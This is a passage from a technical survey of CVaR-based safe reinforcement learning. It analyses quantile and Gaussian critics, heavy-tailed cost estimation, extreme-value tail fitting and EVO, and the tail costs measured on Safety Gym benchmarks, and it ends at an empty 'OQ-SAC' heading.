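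Greenberg and colleagues call this kind of flat stretch a "tail barrier", and one also stopped the standard CVaR method from learning in their guarded maze. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* note that people often overlook the problem because they assume rewards are continuous. Safety costs are often counts of violations, so ties are common.

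The agent can still learn to avoid failures when ν is inaccurate. If ν were 90, for example, each failure would have a penalty of 100λ. Such an error may occur early in training, while ν is still rising, or later, if ν fluctuates around the VaR. But relying on it is awkward because the algorithm is designed to remove it quickly.

Nearly equal failure costs cause nearly the same problem as equal ones. If failure costs are uniformly distributed between 90 and 110, cutting the failure rate from 50% to 11% lowers the CVaR only from 108 to 101. At first, only the costliest fifth of failures exceed the VaR, so much of the gradient comes from making failures less costly.

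Switching to a quantile critic doesn't help, since a correct one has the same flat region. Greenberg and colleagues found similar limitations in methods that learn the whole return distribution. The Gaussian critic does better here because its estimate falls from 138 to 66 as the failure rate falls from 50% to 11%, which gives the policy a useful training signal. Above a 75% failure rate, however, it penalizes improvement, since the estimate rises from 100 to 151 as an agent that always fails begins to succeed. The mean has neither problem, which is a good reason to start training at α = 1 or to keep a limit on the mean alongside the CVaR constraint.

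### WCSAC's first tests

Yang and colleagues first tested the Gaussian critic in 2021 on StaticEnv, a task in which a simulated robot starts at a random position and drives to a fixed goal near a fixed hazard. Each step in the hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 15. The results come from 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three training runs. SAC-Lagrangian is SAC with a limit on the mean cost.

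| Method | Mean cost | Worst 90% | Worst half | Worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 18.1 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

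SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost, but the cost of its worst tenth of episodes was nearly ten times the budget. Each WCSAC agent met the constraint for its own risk level, but only the one trained at α = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth below 15. It did so by 0.7, a margin that means little because the figure averages 30 episodes from three different policies.

These costs were far from normally distributed. For SAC-Lagrangian and the two more cautious WCSAC agents, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost about ten times the overall mean, which is possible only if the other nine-tenths cost almost nothing. The Gaussian critic may have succeeded because it overestimated the risk. The agents trained at α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 used less than a third of their budgets. A policy that costs 90 in 2% of episodes and nothing in the rest would closely match the α = 0.5 agent's mean,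 worst half and worst tenth. Its true CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3.6, but the Gaussian formula gives about 12.

On a second task, where the goal and hazards moved between episodes, all the constrained methods except CPO ended training with an acceptable mean cost.

### SpyGame

The 2022 paper compared the two critics on a toy problem built to produce either one or two clusters of costs. On each mission, a spy chooses how boldly to act, from a = 0 to a = 1. The mission's cost is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a. Its reward is uniform between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a², so bolder missions earn more on average.

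In the unimodal game, every spy completes 100 missions with a budget of 25, and the total of so many independent costs is close to normal. In the bimodal game, the budget is 15 and a spy must retire after five missions unless the average reward exceeds 0.15. Early retirement produces a cluster of low-cost episodes. Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 30,000 steps, repeated this five times for each risk level, and tested the final policies over 10,000 episodes.

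| Game | Gaussian critic | Quantile critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unimodal | Safe at every risk level tested | Safe at every risk level tested |
| Bimodal | Safe only for α from 0.7 to 1 | Safe at every risk level tested |

In the bimodal game, the Gaussian critic's violations grew as α fell, while the quantile critic left more of the budget unused at low α. In the unimodal game, both critics left more of the budget unused at low α, especially the Gaussian critic.

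Yang and colleagues conclude that the normal approximation underestimates CVaR in the bimodal game, but the game's rules make this doubtful. If the agency checks the average once, after the fifth mission, at most 22.5% of spies can retire early, because even a = 0 earns 0.25 per mission on average. The high-cost cluster therefore contains more than three-quarters of the episodes. For two-valued costs, the normal approximation overestimates CVaR at α = 0.1 once the higher cost has a probability above about 25%.

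About 2.4% of spies who always choose a = 0.15 retire early, at a cost of around 0.75, and the others incur a cost of around 15. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 15.8, while a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives 18.6. An agent using that estimate should have been too cautious. If the critic had estimated zero variance, its CVaR estimate would have been 14.7, which is too low. A poorly learned variance, or some other fault in training, therefore seems a likelier cause of the violations than the normal approximation. The unimodal game also supports this explanation, because the normal formula is nearly exact there and the Gaussian agent was still too cautious.

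### Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues then compared the critics on three robot tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The first was StaticEnv again, with a budget of 8. The other two had a budget of 25. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to goals among several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. They used ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes. Each cost entry gives the mean, then the average of the worst half.

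| Method | StaticEnv cost | Reward | PointGoal cost | Reward | CarButton cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 18.5 / 19.1 | 0.87 | 62.8 / 71.6 | 28.85 | 201.1 / 247.1 | 21.36 |
| CPO | 9.3 / 14.7 | −0.63 | 43.0 / 50.4 | 21.48 | 80.2 / 116.3 | 3.62 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6.3 / 8.9 | −0.76 | 24.5 / 30.1 | 17.81 | 26.2 / 35.1 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 8.0 / 13.4 | 0.75 | 40.4 / 61.2 | 23.08 | 65.0 / 80.9 | 11.45 |
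| Quantile, α = 1 | 7.8 / 9.6 | 0.46 | 23.4 / 28.7 | 15.46 | 24.0 / 32.3 | 1.40 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 6.2 / 7.3 | 0.66 | 37.2 / 38.3 | 19.50 | 58.5 / 63.0 | 7.06 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 5.1 / 7.2 | 0.40 | 20.8 / 22.6 | 9.23 | 16.0 / 20.1 | 0.64 |

Only the quantile critic met its constraint on all three tasks at both risk levels, but doing so lowered its reward. On PointGoal at α = 0.5, it earned less than half as much reward as the Gaussian critic, and on CarButton it earned almost none.

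The table is weaker evidence against the normal distribution than it looks. Yang and colleagues note that the measured costs on PointGoal and CarButton were not normal, but the shape of the distribution cannot explain the difference between the critics on PointGoal at α = 1. At that setting, both critics limit only the mean, and the Gaussian critic doesn't use its variance. Its mean cost was still 40.4, compared with 23.4 for the quantile critic.

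It cannot explain the failures at α = 0.5 either, because the CVaR of a normal distribution is never below its mean. On PointGoal the mean cost was 37.2, so a critic with an accurate mean would have estimated a CVaR above the budget of 25, whatever its variance. Instead, λ quickly settled at a small value, as if the policy were safe. Probably either the critic's mean was too low or the discounted budget was a poor match for the real one. The first explanation is more likely because both critics used the same budget conversion. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may improve exploration and prevent overfitting.

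The gaps between the mean and the worst half are also suspiciously small. In StaticEnv, the average cost of the worst half of unconstrained SAC's episodes was only 3% above the mean, compared with almost twice the mean in the 2021 paper. The task may have changed between the papers. Averaging several episodes before picking the worst half would also shrink the gap, and would hide the tail that the experiment was supposed to measure.

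### Several modes in the actions

"Multimodal" can also describe actions. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, so good actions form two clusters even if both routes always cost the same. A single action can lead to two clusters of costs, such as when it usually does no harm but sometimes causes a crash. A quantile critic can represent the clusters of costs, but the policy needs its own way to represent clusters of actions.

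*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) deals with several modes in the actions. The agent learns only from a fixed dataset, which may contain several good ways to act in the same state. A policy that draws its actions from one bell curve can choose an action between them, which in the obstacle example means driving straight ahead. The main version of the method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and can reproduce separate clusters of actions. A quantile critic predicts the distribution of returns, and training raises the average of the worst tenth while keeping the actions similar to those in the data. The method has no separate cost or budget.

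They illustrate it with a choice between a safe central region of actions, which earns a moderate reward, and a surrounding ring, which earns more on average but sometimes brings a large penalty. Methods that ignored risk tended to choose actions on the ring. Methods that adjusted actions copied from the data often chose actions in the gap between the two regions, where there was little data. The new method chose actions near the safe centre.

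The method had the highest mean return and the highest average return over the worst tenth of episodes among the seven methods compared. The comparison used six datasets from three simulated robots, with rare heavy penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. Each worst-tenth figure averages only about five episodes, because each test had 50. Fukazawa and colleagues also measured how many actions were far from anything in the data on three of the datasets. The share was about 1% for this method, compared with 6% to 35% for the two methods that adjusted copied actions.

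Such stray actions matter more for CVaR than for the mean. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that moving a share of a policy's probability to other actions can change the CVaR by up to that share times the range of outcomes, divided by α. If 1% of actions move from a cost of 0 to a cost of 250, the mean rises by 2.5 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 can rise by 25.

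## Rare and heavy-tailed costs

A cost distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme costs falls off more slowly than exponentially. Most of the robot tasks described so far can't have heavy-tailed costs in this sense, because their episode costs are bounded. If a step costs at most 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, no episode can cost more than 1,000. The mean, variance and CVaR are then finite, and sample estimates converge to them. For such tasks, "heavy-tailed" can only mean that a few episodes cost far more than the rest.

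In practice, the few costly episodes may be too rare to appear in the sample. An upper limit of 1,000 does not help if the agent trains on batches of 20 episodes and 95% of those batches contain no costly episode.

Some costs have no useful upper limit, and financial losses are the clearest example. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) trains an agent for a bank that has sold a call option, which lets the buyer purchase a share at a fixed price. The bank owes more as the share price rises, and the share price has no upper limit. Physical damage does have a limit, but a factory fire can cost so much more than a scratched floor that knowing the limit doesn't help estimate the average.

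### CVaR of a Pareto tail

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. With lowest cost m and index a,

P(C > z) = (m/z)ᵃ for z ≥ m.

A smaller a means a heavier tail. Setting this probability equal to α gives VaR = m × α^(−1/a). CVaR averages this expression over all levels p between 0 and α:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ m p^(−1/a) dp = VaR × a/(a − 1).

The table uses m = 1 and α = 0.1. Its last column replaces every cost above 1,000 with 1,000.

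| Index a | CVaR/VaR | VaR | CVaR | CVaR with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.15 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 6.31 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.64 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 8.11 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

For costs with a Pareto tail, the ratio of CVaR to VaR is the same at every risk level α. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the ratio is 1.37 at α = 0.1 and 1.15 at α = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as α shrinks. When α is small enough, a VaR limit is therefore nearly equivalent to a CVaR limit for normal costs, but this never happens with a Pareto tail.

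At a = 1.1, only about one episode in 2,000 has a cost above 1,000, yet the cap removes more than half of the CVaR. A designer who clips costs to stabilise training may therefore remove most of the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. At a = 2 or above, the same cap barely changes the CVaR.

If a is 1 or less, the integral diverges, so the mean and the CVaR at every risk level are infinite. No policy whose costs have such a tail satisfies a CVaR constraint, but any finite sample gives a finite estimate, which can be under budget.

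When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, CVaR is finite but its sample estimate has infinite variance. With non-negative costs, the estimate is at least the highest cost in the sample divided by the number of tail episodes, and the highest cost has infinite variance. Convergence theorems often exclude this range. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume a finite second moment in their work on single-step costs.

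### Sampling error and missed disasters

When the variance is finite, the standard error of the sample CVaR from n independent episodes is approximately

SD[(C − ν)⁺] / (α√n),

where ν is the VaR and SD is the standard deviation. This follows from the minimisation formula. Near its minimum the formula is flat in ν, so a small error in the estimated VaR hardly matters, and what remains is the error of an ordinary average divided by α. The approximation needs a large sample and a single possible value for the VaR.

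For the Pareto costs with a = 1.5 and the cap at 1,000, the true CVaR is 13.3, and an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 10.4. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the CVaR takes about 6,200 episodes, even though these costs are bounded.

The CVaR of the one-in-a-hundred policy, which costs 250 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, is no easier to estimate. At α = 0.1 it is 25, and the standard error with 100 episodes is also 25. The probability of seeing no disaster is 37% in 100 episodes and 82% in 20.

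With 20 episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes, so the estimate can only be 0, 125 or 250:

| Disasters in 20 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0 |
| One | 17% | 125 |
| Two or more | 2% | 250 |

The estimates average almost exactly 25, although none is close to that value. In the Lagrangian method, λ falls after four batches in five and rises sharply after the others. If λ changes slowly enough, these errors largely cancel, because λ in effect pools many batches. But the policy may have changed a good deal by the time they do.

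*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* updates λ from the empirical CVaR of a sliding window of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate, so errors in the critic do not affect the penalty. The window's length still involves a trade-off, because a short window can miss rare disasters and a long one includes episodes from policies that the agent no longer follows.

Testing a finished policy is simpler because the policy stays fixed, but a policy that exceeds the budget can still pass. If disasters occur in 2% of episodes, the CVaR is 50, twice the budget. A test of 100 episodes still has a 40% chance of containing at most one disaster, in which case the policy passes. If a disaster instead costs 1,000, the policy meets the budget only if disasters occur in at most one episode in 400. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 episodes without a disaster.

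### What robust estimators can do

A concentration bound limits the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than a given error e. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove that for light-tailed costs this probability shrinks exponentially with the number of episodes. They obtain a similar result for heavy tails by assuming only that the p-th moment, E[Cᵖ], is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2. The probability is then at most

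8 × exp(−k × n × (αe)^(p/(p−1))),

where k depends on the distribution.

Because of the exponent, heavier tails require many more episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes at p = 2, eight times as many at p = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at p = 1.1. A Pareto tail with index a has a finite p-th moment only for p below a, so the last two figures are close to the best the bound can give for a = 1.5 and a = 1.1. Lowering α also requires many more episodes. At p = 1.5, moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 at the same error takes 1,000 times as many.

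For heavy-tailed costs, the result of Prashanth and colleagues depends on ignoring the i-th sample if it exceeds a limit that grows with i. To set this limit, the user must know a bound on the p-th moment of the cost. For the one-in-a-hundred policy, with p = 2 and a 5% failure probability, the rule would discard any disaster in the first 299 episodes. The policy also violates their assumption that costs have a continuous distribution without gaps, so their guarantee does not cover it.

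In *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, Holland and Haress (2020) estimate the VaR from half of the sample. In the other half, they set every cost below that estimate to zero, compute a robust average and divide it by α. One such average is the median of means, which splits the costs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. If the variance is finite, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a single episode with an extreme cost can't ruin the estimate.

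Holland and Haress's bound also requires the distribution function to rise at a moderate rate around the VaR, with neither a jump nor a flat stretch. The distribution functions of clustered costs often have both. At α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 215 episodes in each half. Without the condition on the VaR, even more episodes are needed. Holland and Haress compare their result with a bound by Kagrecha and co-authors that assumes only a finite second moment but requires sixteen times as many episodes to halve the error.

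These methods limit the influence of unusual values on the estimated average, but in safety work those values are often the ones that matter. Suppose the designer splits 215 episodes of the one-in-a-hundred policy into five groups of 43. The median of the group averages is zero 76% of the time, although all 215 episodes are free of disasters only 12% of the time. The estimate is therefore often zero even when the data include a disaster. An estimator that usually errs low is poorly suited to a safety constraint, even if it rarely errs by much.

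### The resolution of a quantile critic

A quantile critic trained with the quantile loss can miss a rare disaster even with unlimited data. Many critics learn N quantiles at evenly spaced midpoints, 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to 1 − 1/(2N). A disaster with probability p affects only the quantiles above 1 − p, so the critic can represent it only if N is greater than 1/(2p). For a one-in-a-hundred disaster, the critic needs more than 50 quantiles.

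The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.1 that a perfectly trained critic would compute for the one-in-a-hundred policy. The correct value is 25.

| Quantiles N | Highest level | Quantiles above 0.9 | Of these, equal to 250 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.984 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.990 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 | 1 | 25 |
| 150 | 0.997 | 15 | 1 | 16.7 |

Increasing the number of quantiles from 50 to 51 changes the estimate from zero to twice the true value. Critics that draw their quantile levels at random, like the one Yang and colleagues added to WCSAC in 2022, don't always miss the same part of the distribution. But if such a critic draws eight levels between 0.9 and 1, all eight fall below 0.99 about 43% of the time, so whether it samples the worst 1% of costs varies randomly from draw to draw.

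Learning the top quantiles is also slow. The gradient of the quantile loss depends only on the sign of an error, not its size, so a disaster at 250 raises a quantile estimate no more than a cost of 2 would. In a simple table-based critic with a step size of 1, a disaster raises the estimate of the 0.995-quantile by 0.995 and any other episode lowers it by 0.005, for an average gain of 0.005 per episode. The estimate therefore takes about 50,000 episodes to climb from just above zero to 250. Neural networks with adaptive step sizes can learn faster, but disasters are just as rare in their training data.

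The Huber version of the loss, which is quadratic for errors below κ, can make the CVaR estimate too high as well as too low. If the designer divides the one-in-a-hundred policy's costs by 100 but keeps κ at 1, the true CVaR is 0.25 and the fitted CVaR is 0.42. Lowering κ in proportion to the costs would prevent this.

Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, also criticise quantile regression for distributions with rare extreme values. They replace the top of the critic's learned distribution with a fitted curve and prove that this reduces the variance of its quantile estimates. Their method is designed for risk aversion in general and has no cost budget.

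### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory justifies this kind of curve. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

and the approximation improves as u approaches the top of the distribution. The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess and the shape ξ sets the weight of the tail. A Pareto tail with index a has ξ = 1/a. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, and a tail that ends at a maximum can have a negative ξ.

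The attraction is that moderately bad episodes, which are fairly common, now help to estimate the very bad ones. Davar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a threshold u below the VaR.
2. Subtract it from every cost that exceeds it.
3. Fit ξ and σ to these excesses.
4. Compute the CVaR from the fitted curve.

If s is the fraction of episodes above u divided by α, the formula is

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ).

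At ξ = 0, the expression in the large bracket becomes 1 + log s. The formula holds only for ξ below 1, because CVaR is otherwise infinite.

Suppose that 200 of 2,000 episodes have costs above 40, and that the excess over 40 has mean 20 and variance 800. Matching these two moments gives ξ = 0.25 and σ = 15. For α = 0.001, s is 100 and the estimated CVaR is 233. The ordinary estimate would be the mean of the two highest costs.

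The fitted CVaR depends mostly on the shape parameter ξ. With the same average excess of 20, it would be 152 at ξ = 0 and 420 at ξ = 0.5. A maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from k excesses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.09 here. Two standard errors either way correspond to a CVaR between about 170 and 350, compared with roughly 80 to 390 for the ordinary estimate. The fit is therefore an improvement if the curve has the right form, but it is still imprecise.

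Fitting by moments has a limitation that the formula for ξ makes plain:

ξ = ½ × (1 − (mean excess)²/variance).

This can never reach 0.5, so the method can't detect a tail with infinite variance and tends to underestimate the heaviest tails. Davar and colleagues used it in their option test because it was more stable there than maximum likelihood.

The first test used costs drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, which the fitted curve can match exactly. The policy's single parameter controlled the scale of the costs. At α = 0.002, a batch of 2,000 episodes has only four in the tail. The tail-fitting method approached the best parameter faster than ordinary averaging for ξ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its advantage was larger for heavier tails.

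In the option test, the agent chose what fraction of one component of the bank's risk to remove over 26 weeks, when removing it was expensive. In simulations of a million outcomes for each of several fractions, the best fraction was 0.599, with a CVaR of 40.4 at α = 0.001. Tail fitting came closer to that fraction than ordinary averaging did, with batches of either 1,000 or 10,000 simulated price paths, but neither method converged to it. The advantage of tail fitting was larger with batches of 1,000, where the worst thousandth is a single path.

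Davar and colleagues compute a gradient by changing one policy parameter at a time and running a new batch for each. This is impractical for neural networks. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) instead differentiate the fitted CVaR with respect to all parameters at once. Their hedging network has about 10,000 parameters, so the older method would have needed about 10,000 batches per update.

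This approach requires each episode's loss to vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. That requirement suits a trader whose orders do not move the market, but it is harder to meet for a robot, because a tiny change in steering can decide whether there is a collision.

They trained networks to hedge an option on a share with rare upward jumps, again at α = 0.001. Tail fitting reduced the CVaR faster during roughly the first 15 passes through the data, but after about 20 the two methods had reached the same level. They then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths selected for option payoffs in the top 0.1%.

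| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR training | Tail fitting |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| All paths: maximum | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Extreme paths: maximum | 114.3 | 84.4 |

The lower rows do not show that the tail-fitting policy has a lower CVaR. CVaR averages the worst thousandth of each policy's own losses, which need not occur on the paths with the highest payoffs. Since the two methods ended training with similar CVaRs, some of the tail-fitting policy's worst losses probably occur on other paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

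### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

These hedging agents minimise risk without a separate reward or budget. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring tail fitting into constrained reinforcement learning. Their method, EVO, requires

mean cost + tail margin ≤ d.

The tail margin is a quantile of the generalised Pareto distribution fitted to costs above the mean. EVO therefore limits a quantile, as a VaR constraint does, rather than the average beyond it. EVO updates the policy within a trust region, as CPO does, and replays episodes with extreme rewards or costs more often.

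EVO also adjusts how far into the tail the margin reaches. The reach grows while the mean cost is over budget and shrinks while it is under. If it shrinks to zero, the margin disappears and only the limit on the mean remains. The policy with a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10% has a mean of 10, well under the budget of 25, so its margin would disappear and EVO would accept it. The rule therefore removes caution when the mean is low but rare costs are large, which is the case that motivates tail constraints. It adds caution when the mean is too high, but an ordinary constraint already does that.

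The theoretical guarantee also concerns the mean. Gao and colleagues prove that a new policy's mean cost stays within budget if the margin is large enough to cover the error of the policy update. They also prove that EVO's quantile estimate has a lower variance than quantile regression. But in that proof they use the ordinary sample-quantile formula for both methods and treat the threshold as known, so the lower variance does not come from fitting a curve.

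Because few episodes are extreme, EVO adds episodes from earlier policies. To correct for the change in policy, it multiplies the old cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. If an episode's cost is 100 and the new policy is half as likely to take the action, the cost becomes 50. Standard importance sampling would keep the cost at 100 and count the episode half as much. Both methods give the right average when the ratio covers all the relevant actions, but EVO's puts a cost of 50 into the tail even though no episode may have had that cost. The printed formula also uses the ratio for only one action, although an episode's cost depends on all its actions.

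Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25, with six training runs of ten million steps for each method. They report that EVO's cost quickly fell below the budget on the navigation tasks and stayed there, while CPO and the Gaussian WCSAC exceeded it on some tasks. They scored each method by dividing its average reward by its violation rate during training, then scaled the five methods' scores to sum to 1.

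| Task | EVO | CPO | WCSAC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 0.192 |
| CarGoal | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.212 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 0.233 | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.231 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.180 | 0.214 |

EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, by a clear margin on the first two shown and by very little on several others. The "best other method" was always Sauté or Simmer, which both add safety information to the agent's state.

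EVO violated its budget less often than these alternatives, but the results don't show how bad its worst episodes were, because the curves plot averages and the score counts violations regardless of size. It is also unclear how much the fitted tail contributes. When Gao and colleagues replaced the tail margin with a constant quantile limit, the agent still met the constraint but earned less reward, which suggests that the adaptive margin mainly avoids needless caution.

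The fit takes under ten seconds in a training run of about twelve hours. It normally used 20 samples, and on one task ten were enough to satisfy the constraint. But with 20 excesses and a shape parameter of ξ = 0.25, the standard error of the estimated shape is 0.28, larger than the shape itself. Good training results with such a rough fit imply that EVO doesn't need an accurate tail estimate to keep the mean cost within budget.

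### Objections to fitting a tail

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival to EVO, argues that tail fitting is too fragile for online reinforcement learning because policies keep changing, data are correlated, and costs pile up at zero or at a clipping limit. Some of these objections are much stronger than others.

Costs of zero don't affect the fit if the threshold is above them, because the fit uses only the excesses. Repeated values in the tail are a more serious problem. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes, every excess over the mean is 90. These excesses have zero variance, so the moment formula divides by zero, and maximum likelihood has no finite best fit either. Clipping costs at the budget causes the same problem, because every violation then has the same cost.

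Correlation matters much more for the remaining costs that critics learn from than for whole episodes. Episodes are independent if they start separately and follow the same policy, but consecutive steps within an episode share most of their future. If the remaining costs at any two steps of a 1,000-step episode have a correlation of 0.5, all 1,000 values carry about as much information as two independent ones. A standard error that treats all 1,000 as independent would be more than twenty times too small.

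A changing policy is a problem for every estimate that pools old episodes, including a plain average. Tail fitting reduces the number of episodes needed at each risk level, but it also depends on the shape of the tail, which can change with the policy. A policy that learns to avoid minor scrapes but not rare crashes would have fewer moderate costs and a heavier tail, and a fit to older episodes would miss the change.

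A high threshold leaves too few excesses to fit, but lowering it weakens the justification for the curve. Davar and colleagues test 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles and look for the lowest one above which the fit remains acceptable. If no threshold passes, they use the ordinary sample CVaR. They also exclude any fit with ξ above 0.9, so the tails that appear heaviest can end up with the least reliable estimator. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing the test does not show that the curve is correct. With few excesses, the test has little power to reject a bad curve.

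EVO avoids searching for a threshold by setting it at the mean, where the theory gives little reason to expect a good fit. Gao and colleagues found that the curve fitted their training data better than a normal distribution, but a normal distribution is easy to improve on when costs are skewed. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together, and suggest stretching the costs before fitting the curve.

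Multimodal costs cause a deeper problem, because tail fitting assumes that extreme episodes are worse versions of moderately bad ones. Suppose a robot's ordinary costs are exponential with a mean of 5, but one episode in 10,000 ends in a fall that costs 1,000. A sample of 2,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no falls. In that case, a perfect fit to the ordinary costs gives a CVaR of about 40 at α = 0.001, while the true value is about 136. If falls and ordinary costs have different causes, data on ordinary costs contain no information about falls, whatever threshold is used for the tail fit. The designer must deliberately produce falls in a simulator or estimate their probability and cost from another source.

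## Measured tail costs on benchmark tasks

On simulated robot tasks, some agents trained with CVaR methods kept their worst episodes within the cost budget. But where they did so most clearly, agents trained on mean cost did about as well. The results conflict on tasks where robots must avoid hazards.

Most papers report only the mean cost of a trained policy. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the tail, in the same way for every algorithm. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, using the policy's average action at every step instead of sampling one. They added up each episode's cost without discounting and averaged the ten highest totals. They counted a method as safe on a task only if this average was within the budget of 25 in every training run.

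### Algorithms that limit the mean

They began with five algorithms that limit mean cost: CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and Lagrangian versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO (an older trust-region method). In all three tasks, a simple robot has to avoid hazards while driving to goals (PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2) or pressing the right buttons (PointButton1).

| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Share of all cost in worst tenth |
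|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
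| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but in eight of the nine rows the mean cost was over budget too. CVaR is never below the mean, so the tails in those rows had to be over budget. Training failed to meet the ordinary constraint in these rows, so they are weak evidence that a limit on the mean allows high tail costs. Only CPO's result fits the paper's title, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, and CPO earned about a ninth of the reward of the best algorithms on that task.

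The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that the three high-reward algorithms on PointGoal1 spread their cost over many episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 incurred almost all of its cost in a few. This SAC-Lagrangian result comes from a single training run.

### Stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint:

- Feasibility gating: a critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Where it can, the agent maximises reward, and elsewhere it only tries to avoid violations.
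- Budget as state: the agent observes how much of its budget is left and receives a penalty in place of reward once it has overspent.
- Tail-driven multiplier: λ rises or falls with the CVaR of recent episodes, or with their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, while the cost critic still predicts the mean.
- Quantile critic: the policy's penalty is the CVaR estimated by a critic with 32 quantiles.

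They trained 38 agents in this way, with one run per setting. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. None of the 16 constrained agents given the standard test on that task was tail-safe. On PointButton1, where they tested only the last two kinds, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

These agents earned less reward without being safer. SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian had lower tail costs on PointGoal1, at 116 and 110, and still earned a reward of about 25.

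Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise dangerous actions without also penalising useful ones. That could explain the lost reward, but not the high cost. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays still incurs no cost. A tail-safe policy therefore probably exists, even if it is useless, and training failed to find it.

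One possible reason is the shortage of tail episodes. The tail-driven multiplier used only the last ten episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode.

### OQ-SAC

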